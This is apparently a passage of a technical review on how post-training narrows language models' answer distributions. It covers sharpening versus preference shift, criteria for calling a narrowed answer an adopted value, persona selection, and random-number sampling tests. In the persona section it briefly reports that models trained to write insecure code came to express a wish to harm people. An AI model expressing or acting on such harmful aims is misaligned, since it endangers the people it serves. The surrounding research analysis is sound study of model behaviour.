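Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for collapse under equal rewards. They leave the KL penalty aside and follow the probabilities during training for reward alone. If aᵢ is the amount by which answer i's reward exceeds the current average, then

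d/dt ln(qᵢ / qⱼ) = qᵢ aᵢ − qⱼ aⱼ

How strongly training pushes the model towards an answer depends on how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model outputs 1 in 50 per cent of attempts, 2 in 30 per cent and something invalid in the rest. If either number receives a reward of 1 and anything else receives 0, both numbers receive 0.2 more than the average reward. Multiplying this by each number's frequency gives a push of 0.10 for 1 and 0.06 for 2, so the gap between them widens although their rewards are identical.

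The equation has this effect only when some answers earn less reward than others. If all earned the same, none would beat the average and their probabilities would not change. Sinha and colleagues argue that the KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. Training can therefore produce a narrower distribution than its stated optimum, and a narrow result does not prove that raters preferred the answer that came to dominate.

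Training a model to imitate human answers instead has its optimum at the distribution of those answers, without raising it to a power of 10 or 100. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small instruction-tuned models on responses to three large surveys. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree, and divided it by the same figure for people. In the made-up poll, this ratio would be about 2.6 for the post-trained model and 0.76 for the base model. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. Collapse is therefore not inherent in language models or in post-training as a whole. However, Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data does not remove the effects built into preference training.

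A theorem by Juneja and colleagues appears to rule out collapse even for preference training. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model, because the exponential factor is never zero. They conclude that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

The support of a distribution is the set of answers with any probability above zero, however small. An answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times less likely than another is still in the support, though it will practically never be sampled. Real models can also have large gaps. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured differences of more than 14 nats between options on some prompts, which is odds of over a million to one. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty shrinks.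 The theorem does guarantee that the log-odds between any two answers are finite, so the less likely answers still carry information about how a distribution narrowed.

### Splitting the change into sharpening and shift

That information is easiest to use if the change between the base and post-trained models has two separate parts. For answers i and j, with p now the base model's probabilities and q the post-trained model's,

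ln(qᵢ / qⱼ) = g · ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) + dᵢⱼ

The sharpening factor g multiplies all the base model's log-odds. A g of 1 leaves the spread unchanged, a larger g sharpens the distribution, and a g between 0 and 1 flattens it. The number dᵢⱼ is the shift in favour of answer i over answer j.

The optimum in Zhang and colleagues' account has this form, with g = 1 + α/β and d equal to the difference in true usefulness divided by β. Slocum and colleagues derive an optimum of the same form, where g = β/w and d comes from the raters' shares. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the sharpening part from a model's move probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. It subtracts the average log-probability of the available moves from each move's log-probability, plots the values after training against those before, and fits a straight line. A slope above 1 indicates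 sharpening, and the line's R² measures how much of the change sharpening alone can explain.

Training could produce the post-trained result in the made-up poll in two quite different ways. One is pure sharpening, with g = 10 and no shift. In the other, g stays at 1, and raters prefer "strongly support" to each of the other options by 62 to 38 but have no preference among the rest. With β = 0.1, this preference multiplies the odds of "strongly support" against each other option by (62/38)¹⁰, or about 134, which corresponds to d = 4.9.

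| Option | Base model | Sharpening only | Shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0.40 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Somewhat support | 0.25 | 0.0090 | 0.0046 |
| Somewhat oppose | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 0.0028 |

The sharpened and shifted distributions give the leading option almost the same probability, and both have entropy close to zero. They differ in the relative probabilities of the other options. In the base model, "somewhat support" was 1.25 times as likely as "somewhat oppose". Sharpening raises that ratio to the tenth power, which gives about 9.3, while the shift leaves it at 1.25.

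The preference behind the shift is weak. If one set of rewards describes these raters, only about 35 per cent would name "strongly support" as their favourite of the four options, less than the base model's probability of 0.40. A probability of 0.99 can therefore come from raters who lean only slightly towards an answer, or who have no preference about its content.

Distinguishing sharpening from the shift takes precise measurements. In 10,000 sampled answers, sharpening would produce the three losing options about 90, 10 and 1 times, while the shift would produce them about 46, 37 and 28 times. In 100 answers, either would produce only about one losing answer. Log-probabilities, where available, remove the need for large samples, but a slight preference for the letter B over the letter C can matter most at probabilities well below 0.01.

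### Why one question cannot separate them

With only two options, there is no second losing option to compare with the first. Suppose a base model splits 0.60 to 0.40 and the post-trained model splits 0.99 to 0.01. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 4.60. This fits a g of 11.3 with no shift, a g of 1 with a shift of 4.19, or a g of 5 with a shift of 2.57. It also fits a g of 20 with a shift of −3.51, in which case training shifted the model away from the winning answer but sharpening more than offset the shift. One equation cannot determine both g and the shift, and repeating the question only measures their combined effect more precisely.

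More options help only if we know something about the shift. Four options give three independent log-odds, but g and the three shifts make four unknowns. The comparison in the table worked because the raters in the example had no preference among the losing options. If their preferences had followed the base model's log-probabilities, a reward for content would have produced the same numbers as sharpening.

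A straight-line fit has the same weakness. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, applied to the shift-only column in the table, would give a slope of about 6.1 and an R² of about 0.81. A researcher could easily mistake this for strong sharpening with a little noise, although the true g is 1. The shift happened to favour the option that was already ahead, so most of it appears in the slope.

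Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem alone, because each new two-option question adds its own unknown shift. Progress requires two assumptions. The first is that g is the same for every question. Zhang and colleagues' account would imply this if typicality bias were equally strong on every subject, but raters may reward conventional wording more in, say, medical advice than in jokes.

The other assumption has to limit the shifts. A researcher could assume that all questions about one value have the same shift. If a base model gives the individualist answer a probability of 0.60 on one question and 0.30 on another, and the post-trained model gives it 0.96 and 0.37, the two equations have one solution, with a g of about 3 and a shift of about 2. A third question would then test the assumption, because the same g and shift would have to predict the post-trained model's probability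 on it. Alternatively, a researcher could estimate g from questions where raters should not care about the content, and apply it to opinion questions. This works only to the extent that raters are in fact neutral about the content of the questions chosen.

It is also possible to let the shifts vary, provided that they are unrelated to the base model's log-odds. If x stands for those log-odds, the fitted slope over many questions is

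slope = g + cov(d, x) / var(x)

The last term disappears when shifts are as likely to go against the base model's leading answer as with it. This may often not hold, because raters may share the common opinions that the base model learned from its training text. Shifts would then mostly favour answers that were already ahead, and the slope would overstate sharpening. Errors in measuring the base model's log-odds instead lower the slope and make sharpening look like shift. Asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes part of that error.

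*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) fits a single temperature across many questions to bring a post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model. This assumes that g in the equation is the same for every question and that there are no shifts. It is a reasonable shortcut for adjusting confidence on factual questions, but it cannot detect a changed opinion.

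The reference model in preference training has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the original base model with the finished assistant combines the effects of all the stages. Identifying which stage produced the sharpening requires measurements after each one.

### What a change of leader shows

Sharpening alone cannot change which option leads, because it multiplies the log-odds by a positive g, which never changes their sign. A reversal therefore always involves a shift, as in the earlier example of a model that came to favour "somewhat oppose". *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves the equivalent fact about temperature, which never changes a classifier's most likely class and so never changes its accuracy.

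A tiny preference among raters can cause such a reversal. In the made-up poll, "somewhat oppose" starts at half the probability of "strongly support". With a β of 0.1 and a g of 1, the two become equally likely once 51.7 per cent of raters prefer "somewhat oppose" to "strongly support". A preference of 65 to 35 over each of the other options would raise "somewhat oppose" from 0.20 to 0.99. Sharpening makes reversals harder because it also multiplies the lead the shift must overcome. At a g of 10, "somewhat oppose" would need a shift of 6.9 to match "strongly support", compared with 0.69 at a g of 1.

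The absence of a reversal is weak evidence against a shift, because a shift towards the leading answer never produces one, and a shift away from it may be too small to overcome the sharpening.

The rule applies to the items whose probabilities training sharpens, which for free-text answers are whole replies. A temperature setting, by contrast, acts on one token at a time. Suppose a base model expresses support for a policy in six different sentences, each with a probability of 0.10, and opposition in two sentences, each with a probability of 0.20, so that support leads by 0.60 to 0.40. Squaring the eight probabilities and renormalising keeps the sentences in the same order, but opposition now leads by 0.57 to 0.43 because its probability was concentrated in fewer sentences. A change in the most likely option letter therefore rules out pure sharpening, but a change in the most likely opinion,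 when a researcher has coded opinions from free text, does not.

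## When a narrowed answer counts as an adopted value

If a post-trained model puts 0.99 on "strongly support", it is tempting to say that the model supports the policy. That conclusion rests on five claims:

1. The model would give this answer about as often as the 0.99 implies.
2. Training favoured the answer for its content, and did more than magnify a lead the answer already had.
3. The model is responding to what the option says, and not to its letter, its position or the wording of the question.
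4. The model's answers to related questions lean the same way.
5. The preference belongs to the model, and not just to a role it is playing.

Comparing letter probabilities with written answers tests the first claim. Wang and colleagues found that the claim failed badly for the smallest Llama 2 model. The next three claims give practical criteria for a value shift.

| Criterion | What a pass counts against | When it can mislead |
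|---|---|---|
| The leading answer changes, not just its margin | Pure sharpening | The base model was close to a tie, or the shift favoured the answer already ahead |
| The answer survives rewording and reordered options | A habit of picking a letter or echoing a phrase | The consistency score also depends on how spread out the answers are |
| The answer appears in free text as well as in choices | An opinion that exists only because the format forces a choice | Whoever sorts the free text misreads hedged replies |
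| Related answers move in a coherent direction | A single memorised reply | The base model's answers were already coherent |

The fifth claim needs separate treatment because a model could meet all four criteria while speaking as one of many characters it can imitate.

### Human opinion sharpened to a single answer

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 held unusual opinions or had collapsed onto the most common opinions of certain groups. They sharpened each political group's answers with a temperature of 0.001, which raises every answer's share to the power of 1,000 and leaves nearly all the weight on the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates, closer than any other model in the study.

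In the made-up poll, the post-trained model's answers have a similarity of about 0.74 to the people's actual answers. Their similarity to the people's sharpened answers is at least 0.99, because both are almost entirely "strongly support". The comparison can therefore distinguish a model that nearly always gives an unpopular answer from one that gives the popular answer too often.

Comparing the model's answers with sharpened human answers cannot show how the model came to give those answers. The base model's most likely answers may already have matched those of liberals and moderates, in which case sharpening alone would produce the result. Or post-training may have changed which answers were most likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to sharpen the base model's answers too and compare them with the same groups. They sharpened only the human answers and had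 no matching base model to test.

Post-training did not give text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-003 a more uniform political outlook across topics. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on topics such as religion. The researchers scored consistency as the share of 23 topics on which a model's closest group was also its closest group overall, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575 and text-davinci-001 scored 0.405, both below the base model ada at 0.622.

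This is weak evidence against an adopted value, since many people are liberal on taxes and conservative on religion, and "liberal" names a group rather than a single value. The base models may also score well simply because a flat distribution tends to be closest to whichever group has the most varied answers, which may be the same group on topic after topic.

### Rewording and reordering

A model's preference for an option should not depend on how the options are laid out. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human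 data.

The study used a temperature of zero, so a tiny disturbance would be enough to flip the answer of a model that was split 0.51 to 0.49. The same flip in a model at 0.99 would be much more serious, because the new layout would have to shift the probabilities much further. The study does not report how confident the models were before they switched, so it shows that survey answers are fragile but not whether the narrowest ones are.

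Prompts can also shift written answers. When Wang and colleagues changed the sample answer in their prompt from "C" to "A/B/C", both the letters and the written answers of the largest Llama 2 model shifted towards A and B. Agreement between the two formats therefore doesn't prove a preference if the prompt gives the same hint for both.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran a much broader test in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. They measured how much a model's distribution over "supports" and "opposes" changed across paraphrases of a question, related questions, multiple-choice and free-text formats, and translations. Their score is zero when the distributions are identical. With two options, it reaches about 0.46 when a model switches from certain support to certain opposition.

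On related questions about topics in the United States, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had an average inconsistency score of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for its post-trained version and 0.29 for human participants. Post-training seems to have made the model's answers less consistent, whereas adopting a value would make them more consistent.

The score, however, favours models with flat distributions. Suppose a base model gives support for euthanasia a probability of 0.60 on one question and 0.40 on the next. Its leading answer has reversed, but it scores only about 0.07. A post-trained model that makes the same reversal, from 0.99 to 0.01, scores about 0.44. The base model's lower average may therefore mean only that it never strongly favoured either answer. Human participants are at a disadvantage because each of their answers counts as a certainty.

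Comparing the post-trained model with people is fairer, since both usually commit to one side, and the model was more consistent than people were. Like people, it was more consistent on some topics than on others. It scored about zero on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Counting how often the leading answer reverses would be a better way to compare base and post-trained models than measuring the distance between distributions.

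Most of the post-trained models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. A Japanese model built on Llama 2 was 57 per cent more consistent across related questions when it chose from a list. So some of the apparent firmness of these models' opinions came from the list of options.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

If a model has a value, its choices should be consistent with each other even when the options have little in common. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models many pairs of these events and asked which event in each pair they preferred. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would be counted as indifferent.

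The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a noise level σₓ, and chose these numbers to fit the model's choices:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in utility, measured in units of noise, into a probability. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. If a model decided every pair by an independent coin flip and stuck to the results, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

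*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject, so models clearly do not pick answers at random in this format.

But a probability of 0.99 does not measure the strength of a preference. Under the formula, the probability reaches 0.99 when the difference in average utility is 2.33 times the combined noise. Training could reach that ratio by widening the difference or by reducing the noise, and reducing the noise without changing the utilities is much like sharpening.

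Narrowing can also reduce the number of cycles without making the underlying ranking more coherent. If a model ranks three outcomes in a fixed order and picks the higher-ranked of any two with a probability of 0.60, sampling one choice for each pair gives a cycle 24 per cent of the time, almost as often as coin flips would. With the same order and a probability of 0.99, the rate drops to just under 1 per cent. A low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence that a confident model has a ranking, but the rate may fall only because models have become more confident.

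Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes and suggest that shared pre-training data explains why larger models' rankings resemble each other. If they are right, some of the values that post-trained models express come from the base model, and post-training only makes them easier to see.

### Rankings that depend on the question format

*Utility Engineering* is best known for finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 11 countries and two rating scales. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o had to lean towards one country in each pair, and its answers ranked the countries in a hierarchy. A five-point scale added "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

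They conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated something like this, noting that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They treat its pattern of choices as more revealing than the denial. People, too, may say they are neutral and still show a bias in their decisions.

Both findings can be true of a model that is almost indifferent but breaks ties in a regular way. It would produce an orderly ranking if it had to pick a winner, but would abstain if it could. The forced choices then show the direction of a lean but little about its size, so the ten-to-one exchange rate is much less certain than the existence of some lean. Likewise, when a survey question has no middle option, 0.99 may only be the probability that the model breaks a tie in a particular direction.

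Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a ranking fitted to a fixed set of options may fail when the options change slightly. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, gradually strengthening the feature that made it attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer the stronger versions to that alternative. They compared each version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each, at temperature zero. A series of versions passed if the outcome's win rate never fell from one version to the next.

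Across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of the series passed. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning passed 76 per cent. It identified the stronger of two versions in 98.8 per cent of direct comparisons, so its failures cannot come from misunderstanding which version was better. Letting GPT-5.4 nano reason first raised its score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, so a model's apparent coherence also depends on how long it reasons.

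The study's comparison of two versions of GLM-4.5 is weaker evidence that post-training creates coherent values than it first appears, because the researchers scored the versions differently. The base version passed only 10.1 per cent of the series, against 79.5 per cent for the post-trained version without reasoning. But the researchers used log-probabilities to score the base model and sampled choices to score the post-trained one. The base model fails a series if its probability drops from 0.62 to 0.61, while a post-trained model that picks the same side every time has a constant win rate, which passes, so a model could pass every series by ignoring the changes.

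Two less strict measures in the same study don't favour the post-trained version. A rising curve fitted the base model's win rates slightly better than the post-trained version's (an R² of 0.964 against 0.957), and a test for an upward trend was significant in 87.4 per cent of the base model's series, against 79.1 per cent. Although the difference in scoring affects these figures too, they suggest that the base model's choices already followed the right order of outcomes, and that much of the difference in the pass rate is due to narrowing.

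### When stances change during training

Unlike these studies, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions from the base model through each stage of training, using four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The researchers asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five written answers to each at regular points in training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers agreed with 92 per cent of its judgements in a sample of 100.

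Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the training data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

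This is better evidence of a shift than a single narrow answer, because both runs began with the same base model. Sharpening favours the answers that were already most likely, so it can hardly explain why neutral answers gained most in one run and supportive answers in the other. The changes also appeared in free text and across 50 questions per topic. Still, the researchers averaged over questions, so the figures measure the direction of the answers but not their spread. An average support of 0.50 could mean an even split on every question, or complete support on half of them and none on the rest. A rise in neutral answers may also reflect a rule about how assistants should reply rather than a view about immigration.

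Preference training on two public datasets changed stances less, and Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That doesn't seem to describe all of their results, since one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies usually differed in style or length but took much the same stance.

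The test used generated pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, still hardly moved the model's stance on immigration, because the KL penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned model. DPO moved it much further. It strongly amplified support, which the fine-tuned model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the training data rewarded opposition.

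Adding a constant to an answer's log-odds would produce the same asymmetry. Adding 2 nats raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raises one that starts at 0.10 only to 0.45. The second answer gains about as much probability as the first without becoming the most likely answer.

### One respondent instead of many

Even when a model's stance has been shown to change, it is still unclear whose stance it is. A voter who has made up their mind gives the same answer every time, so if a post-trained model now answers as one respondent, it may be a mistake to compare it with the whole public.

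Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues consider it problematic to attribute values to the underlying model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. On this view, the fifth claim is wrong as it stands, but "the Assistant favours this policy" may be true.

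The entropy of a base model's answers has two sources. If A is the answer and C is the character that the model imitates on a given attempt, then

H(A) = I(A; C) + H(A | C)

The first term on the right is the mutual information, the part of the spread that comes from disagreement between characters. Selecting one character removes it. The second term is the average spread within each character's own answers, which a loss of variety reduces.

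In the made-up poll, the base model's entropy is 1.32 nats. If every character it imitated gave a single answer with a probability of 0.99, the second term would be at most 0.07 nats, and the remaining 1.25 or more would come from disagreement between characters. Post-training could then produce the narrow distribution by selecting one character, without changing any character's answer. Selection alone could also change which answer is most likely. If the selected character came from the 15 per cent who strongly oppose the policy, "strongly oppose" would go from the least likely answer to a probability of 0.99.

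Most of the evidence Marks and colleagues rely on does not come from opinion surveys. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people, though nothing in the training mentioned it. According to the persona account, training a model to write such code should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write it, in other ways too. Applied to opinions, the account predicts that training on one answer will also shift the answers that usually accompany it. A general loss of entropy gives no reason to expect this. Dierking and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since their models took the trained side on questions about work and family that were not in the training data. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

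### Telling a settled character from a loss of variety

The most direct test would restrict the base model to one character, for example by giving it a long interview with one respondent and asking it to continue. A demographic label such as "Democrat" would not be enough, because Democrats disagree among themselves. If the base model's answers became nearly as narrow as the post-trained model's, selecting a character could explain the narrowing. If they remained spread out, post-training must also have reduced the variety within a character.

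Asking the post-trained model to play other people is a weaker test. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their models six identities, including Democrat, Republican and Protestant, and measured how much the answers differed between them. Compared with the differences between the real groups, the base models' differences were about 70 per cent as large and the post-trained models' were about twice as large. The post-trained models could therefore still give different answers, but they exaggerated what each group thinks, and their pattern of differences matched the human one less closely.

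But sharpening can also exaggerate differences. If one group splits 0.60 to 0.40 and another 0.40 to 0.60, turning one distribution into the other requires moving 20 per cent of the probability. Raising the probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to one increases that to about 97 per cent. The result is evidence that the model doesn't simply repeat one answer regardless of the prompt, but it is consistent with both an Assistant playing stereotyped roles and a model that sharpens every distribution it produces.

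Questions with no value at stake are more informative. A person with firm views on abortion can still toss a coin or name several different trees, so a model's failure on such tasks suggests that it has lost variety. The results from Moore and colleagues instead suggest adopted values. Their post-trained model answered consistently about women's rights but less consistently about euthanasia, as their human participants did, and a uniform loss of entropy would not obviously produce that pattern.

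Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest looking for the stage of training at which variety disappears, and checking whether answers given in different roles pass through shared internal representations. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a possible tool for this, the "assistant axis", which is a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the default Assistant character. If pushing a model away from that character made its opinions spread out again while its text stayed coherent, the persona account would gain support. If the answers stayed equally narrow, a general loss of variety would be more likely.

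A model with a settled character should also express the same preferences when it is assigned a different role. Khan and colleagues assigned models the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and asked them to compare cover letters that expressed different cultural values. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. Preferences that change this easily come at least partly from the role.

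### A near tie that becomes near-certainty

Suppose that a base model splits 0.52 to 0.48 between supporting and opposing a policy, and the post-trained model splits 0.99 to 0.01. The leading answer is the same, so the model fails the first criterion for a value shift. But if sharpening were the whole explanation, the exponent would have to be

g = ln(0.99/0.01) / ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 57

If an exponent that large applied to every question, it would turn a base model's split of 0.55 to 0.45 into odds of about 100,000 to one, and a split of 0.60 to 0.40 into odds of about 13 billion to one. Less extreme odds on other questions would rule out a uniform exponent of 57.

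A modest shift explains the same numbers more easily. With the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier typicality bias illustration, sharpening would raise 0.52 only to 0.63. A shift of about 4.1 would account for the rest. With a KL weight of 0.1, raters who prefer support by just 60 to 40 would produce that shift.

But the exponent of 57 depends heavily on the figure of 0.52. If that came from 100 sampled answers, its standard error is 0.05, so the true probability could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.62. At 0.62 the required exponent is only 9.4, and at 0.42 the leading answer has changed. It would take about 2,500 answers for an estimate of 0.52 to be two standard errors above an even split.

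A related question on which the base model leans the other way separates the explanations much better. If the base model gives support a probability of 0.45 there, sharpening with an exponent of 57 would reduce that to about 1 in 100,000. Sharpening with an exponent of 6.7, plus the same shift of 4.1 towards support, would raise it to about 0.94. If the tuned model favours support on several such questions, whichever option is listed first and in free text too, the case for a value shift is strong, even though the most likely answer to the original question never changed.

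If the related questions show no common direction, training may have settled by chance on one of two answers that it rewarded equally. Sinha and colleagues' equation shows how a small early lead can grow in that case. Repeating the training with different random seeds would test this. An answer that became dominant by chance should lose in some runs, whereas one that the training data favours should keep winning.

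## Mode collapse: when a model cannot vary its answers

The direct test for mode collapse is to request variety where no values are at stake, for instance by asking a model for a random number many times. Firm opinions would not stop a model from varying these answers.

### Random numbers and stated odds

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for random numbers and coin flips, making 200 separate calls for each request at a temperature of 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 per cent of calls, and 85 per cent of its coin flips were heads. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but answered 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

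People also favour 7, but less strongly than GPT-4o, which almost always chose it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled psychology studies in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit.

Jang and colleagues also spelled out the odds they wanted, with these results over 200 calls (rounded):

| Odds stated in the prompt | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A 100% |
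| A 50%, B 30%, C 20% | A 98%, B 2%, C 1% |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 100% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% over five options | The first option 100% |

The model followed part of the third instruction, since it never answered 2, 3 or 4. Its answer also depended on which option the prompt favoured. When the researchers swapped the first target to 30 per cent A and 70 per cent B, the answer changed from A in all 200 calls to B in all 200. GPT-4o therefore collapsed onto a single answer for each prompt, but not the same answer for every prompt.

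Stating the 70/30 odds in the prompt increased the model's preference for A over B from 6.5 nats (about 665 to 1) to 14.75 nats (about 2.5 million to 1). This would make sense if the model treated the request as a question with a best answer. Always guessing A in a 70/30 draw is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing A and B in the stated proportions is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues argue that rewards for single answers favour this kind of repetition, though they did not train a model to test the idea.

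Other post-trained models differ widely on the same test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91 per cent, but GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11 per cent. GPT-5.4 produced 59 of the 100 numbers at least once, while 200 fair draws would produce about 87. Its answers were still far from some of the stated odds, but they show that a post-trained model need not collapse as far as GPT-4o did.

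### Base models and their post-trained versions

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so these results can't show what post-training contributed. Jang and colleagues therefore tested smaller open models on five sets of odds, including a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5. The models' error is again the share of probability that would have to move to match the target.

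The average error also rose for Mistral-7B, from 0.20 to 0.45, as it did for Llama and Qwen. Its developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the effect does not require preference training. Supervised fine-tuning may have this effect because example replies tend to show a single answer to each kind of question, and the answers of a model that imitates them closely will also vary little.

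Two further comparisons help to locate the cause.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (more training, no instructions) | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.540 |

OLMo-2's developers released a version after each stage of training, and the error grew at every stage. Because each stage builds on the one before, these results show where the error accumulated, but not what each method would do alone. A large amount of extra training probably doesn't harm sampling by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers trained the same base model on trillions more tokens without instruction data, and the resulting model had slightly lower error than the base model.

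The base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models got a plain instruction in chat format, so part of the difference could come from the prompts. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

weights(α) = base + α × (post-trained − base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released post-trained model, and 1.25 extends the change from post-training by a quarter. As α increased, Qwen2.5's error rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then 0.519, and the average probability of its most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and then 0.95. The error of OLMo-2's fine-tuned version also rose, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. The post-trained Qwen model had an error of 0.540 with its usual chat prompt, so the prompt format seems to account for about a quarter of the increase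 in error over the base model, and the weights for the rest.

One result does not fit a general inability to vary answers. After post-training, the error of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.05 to 0.41 on the fair coin but fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on the 70/30 choice, an almost exact match. A general inability should affect both tasks, so either the model lost the ability to vary only on some tasks or the 70/30 match is a coincidence.

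Ansari's study covers more models and has no sampling error, because it calculates the probability of every number directly. If v is a way of writing the number n as tokens, then

P(n) = Σᵥ P(v | prompt) · P(stop | prompt, v)

The last factor is the probability that the model stops there, which matters because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions on numbers from 1 to 30, and all 15 post-trained models were further from an even spread. Gemma-3-4B's error rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, because the post-trained version put a probability of 0.9996 on 17. SmolLM2-1.7B changed least, from 0.145 to 0.260.

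The most likely number also changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. In many of the base models it was only slightly more likely than the others, so a small shift could change it. But the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times an even share. After post-training, the model gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never answered 17. Sharpening alone would have made 17 more likely, so something else must also have shifted the distribution. It could have been post-training or the change of prompt, since Ansari gave the base models worked examples.

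Some of these shifts were common to most models. Base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than an even share of the probability, while the typical post-trained model gave them 6 per cent of an even share. Post-trained models also almost never returned the lowest or highest number allowed. So post-training can change which answer is most likely, and make models consistently favour some kinds of answer, on a question that doesn't involve values.

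### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer in separate calls may still be able to reproduce the correct odds within a single response. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the same five sets of odds. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and their average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, even when they told the model about its bias, showed it 20 examples or had it reason step by step. The other two asked for a list of 20 answers or for the percentages, and their average error was 0.03.

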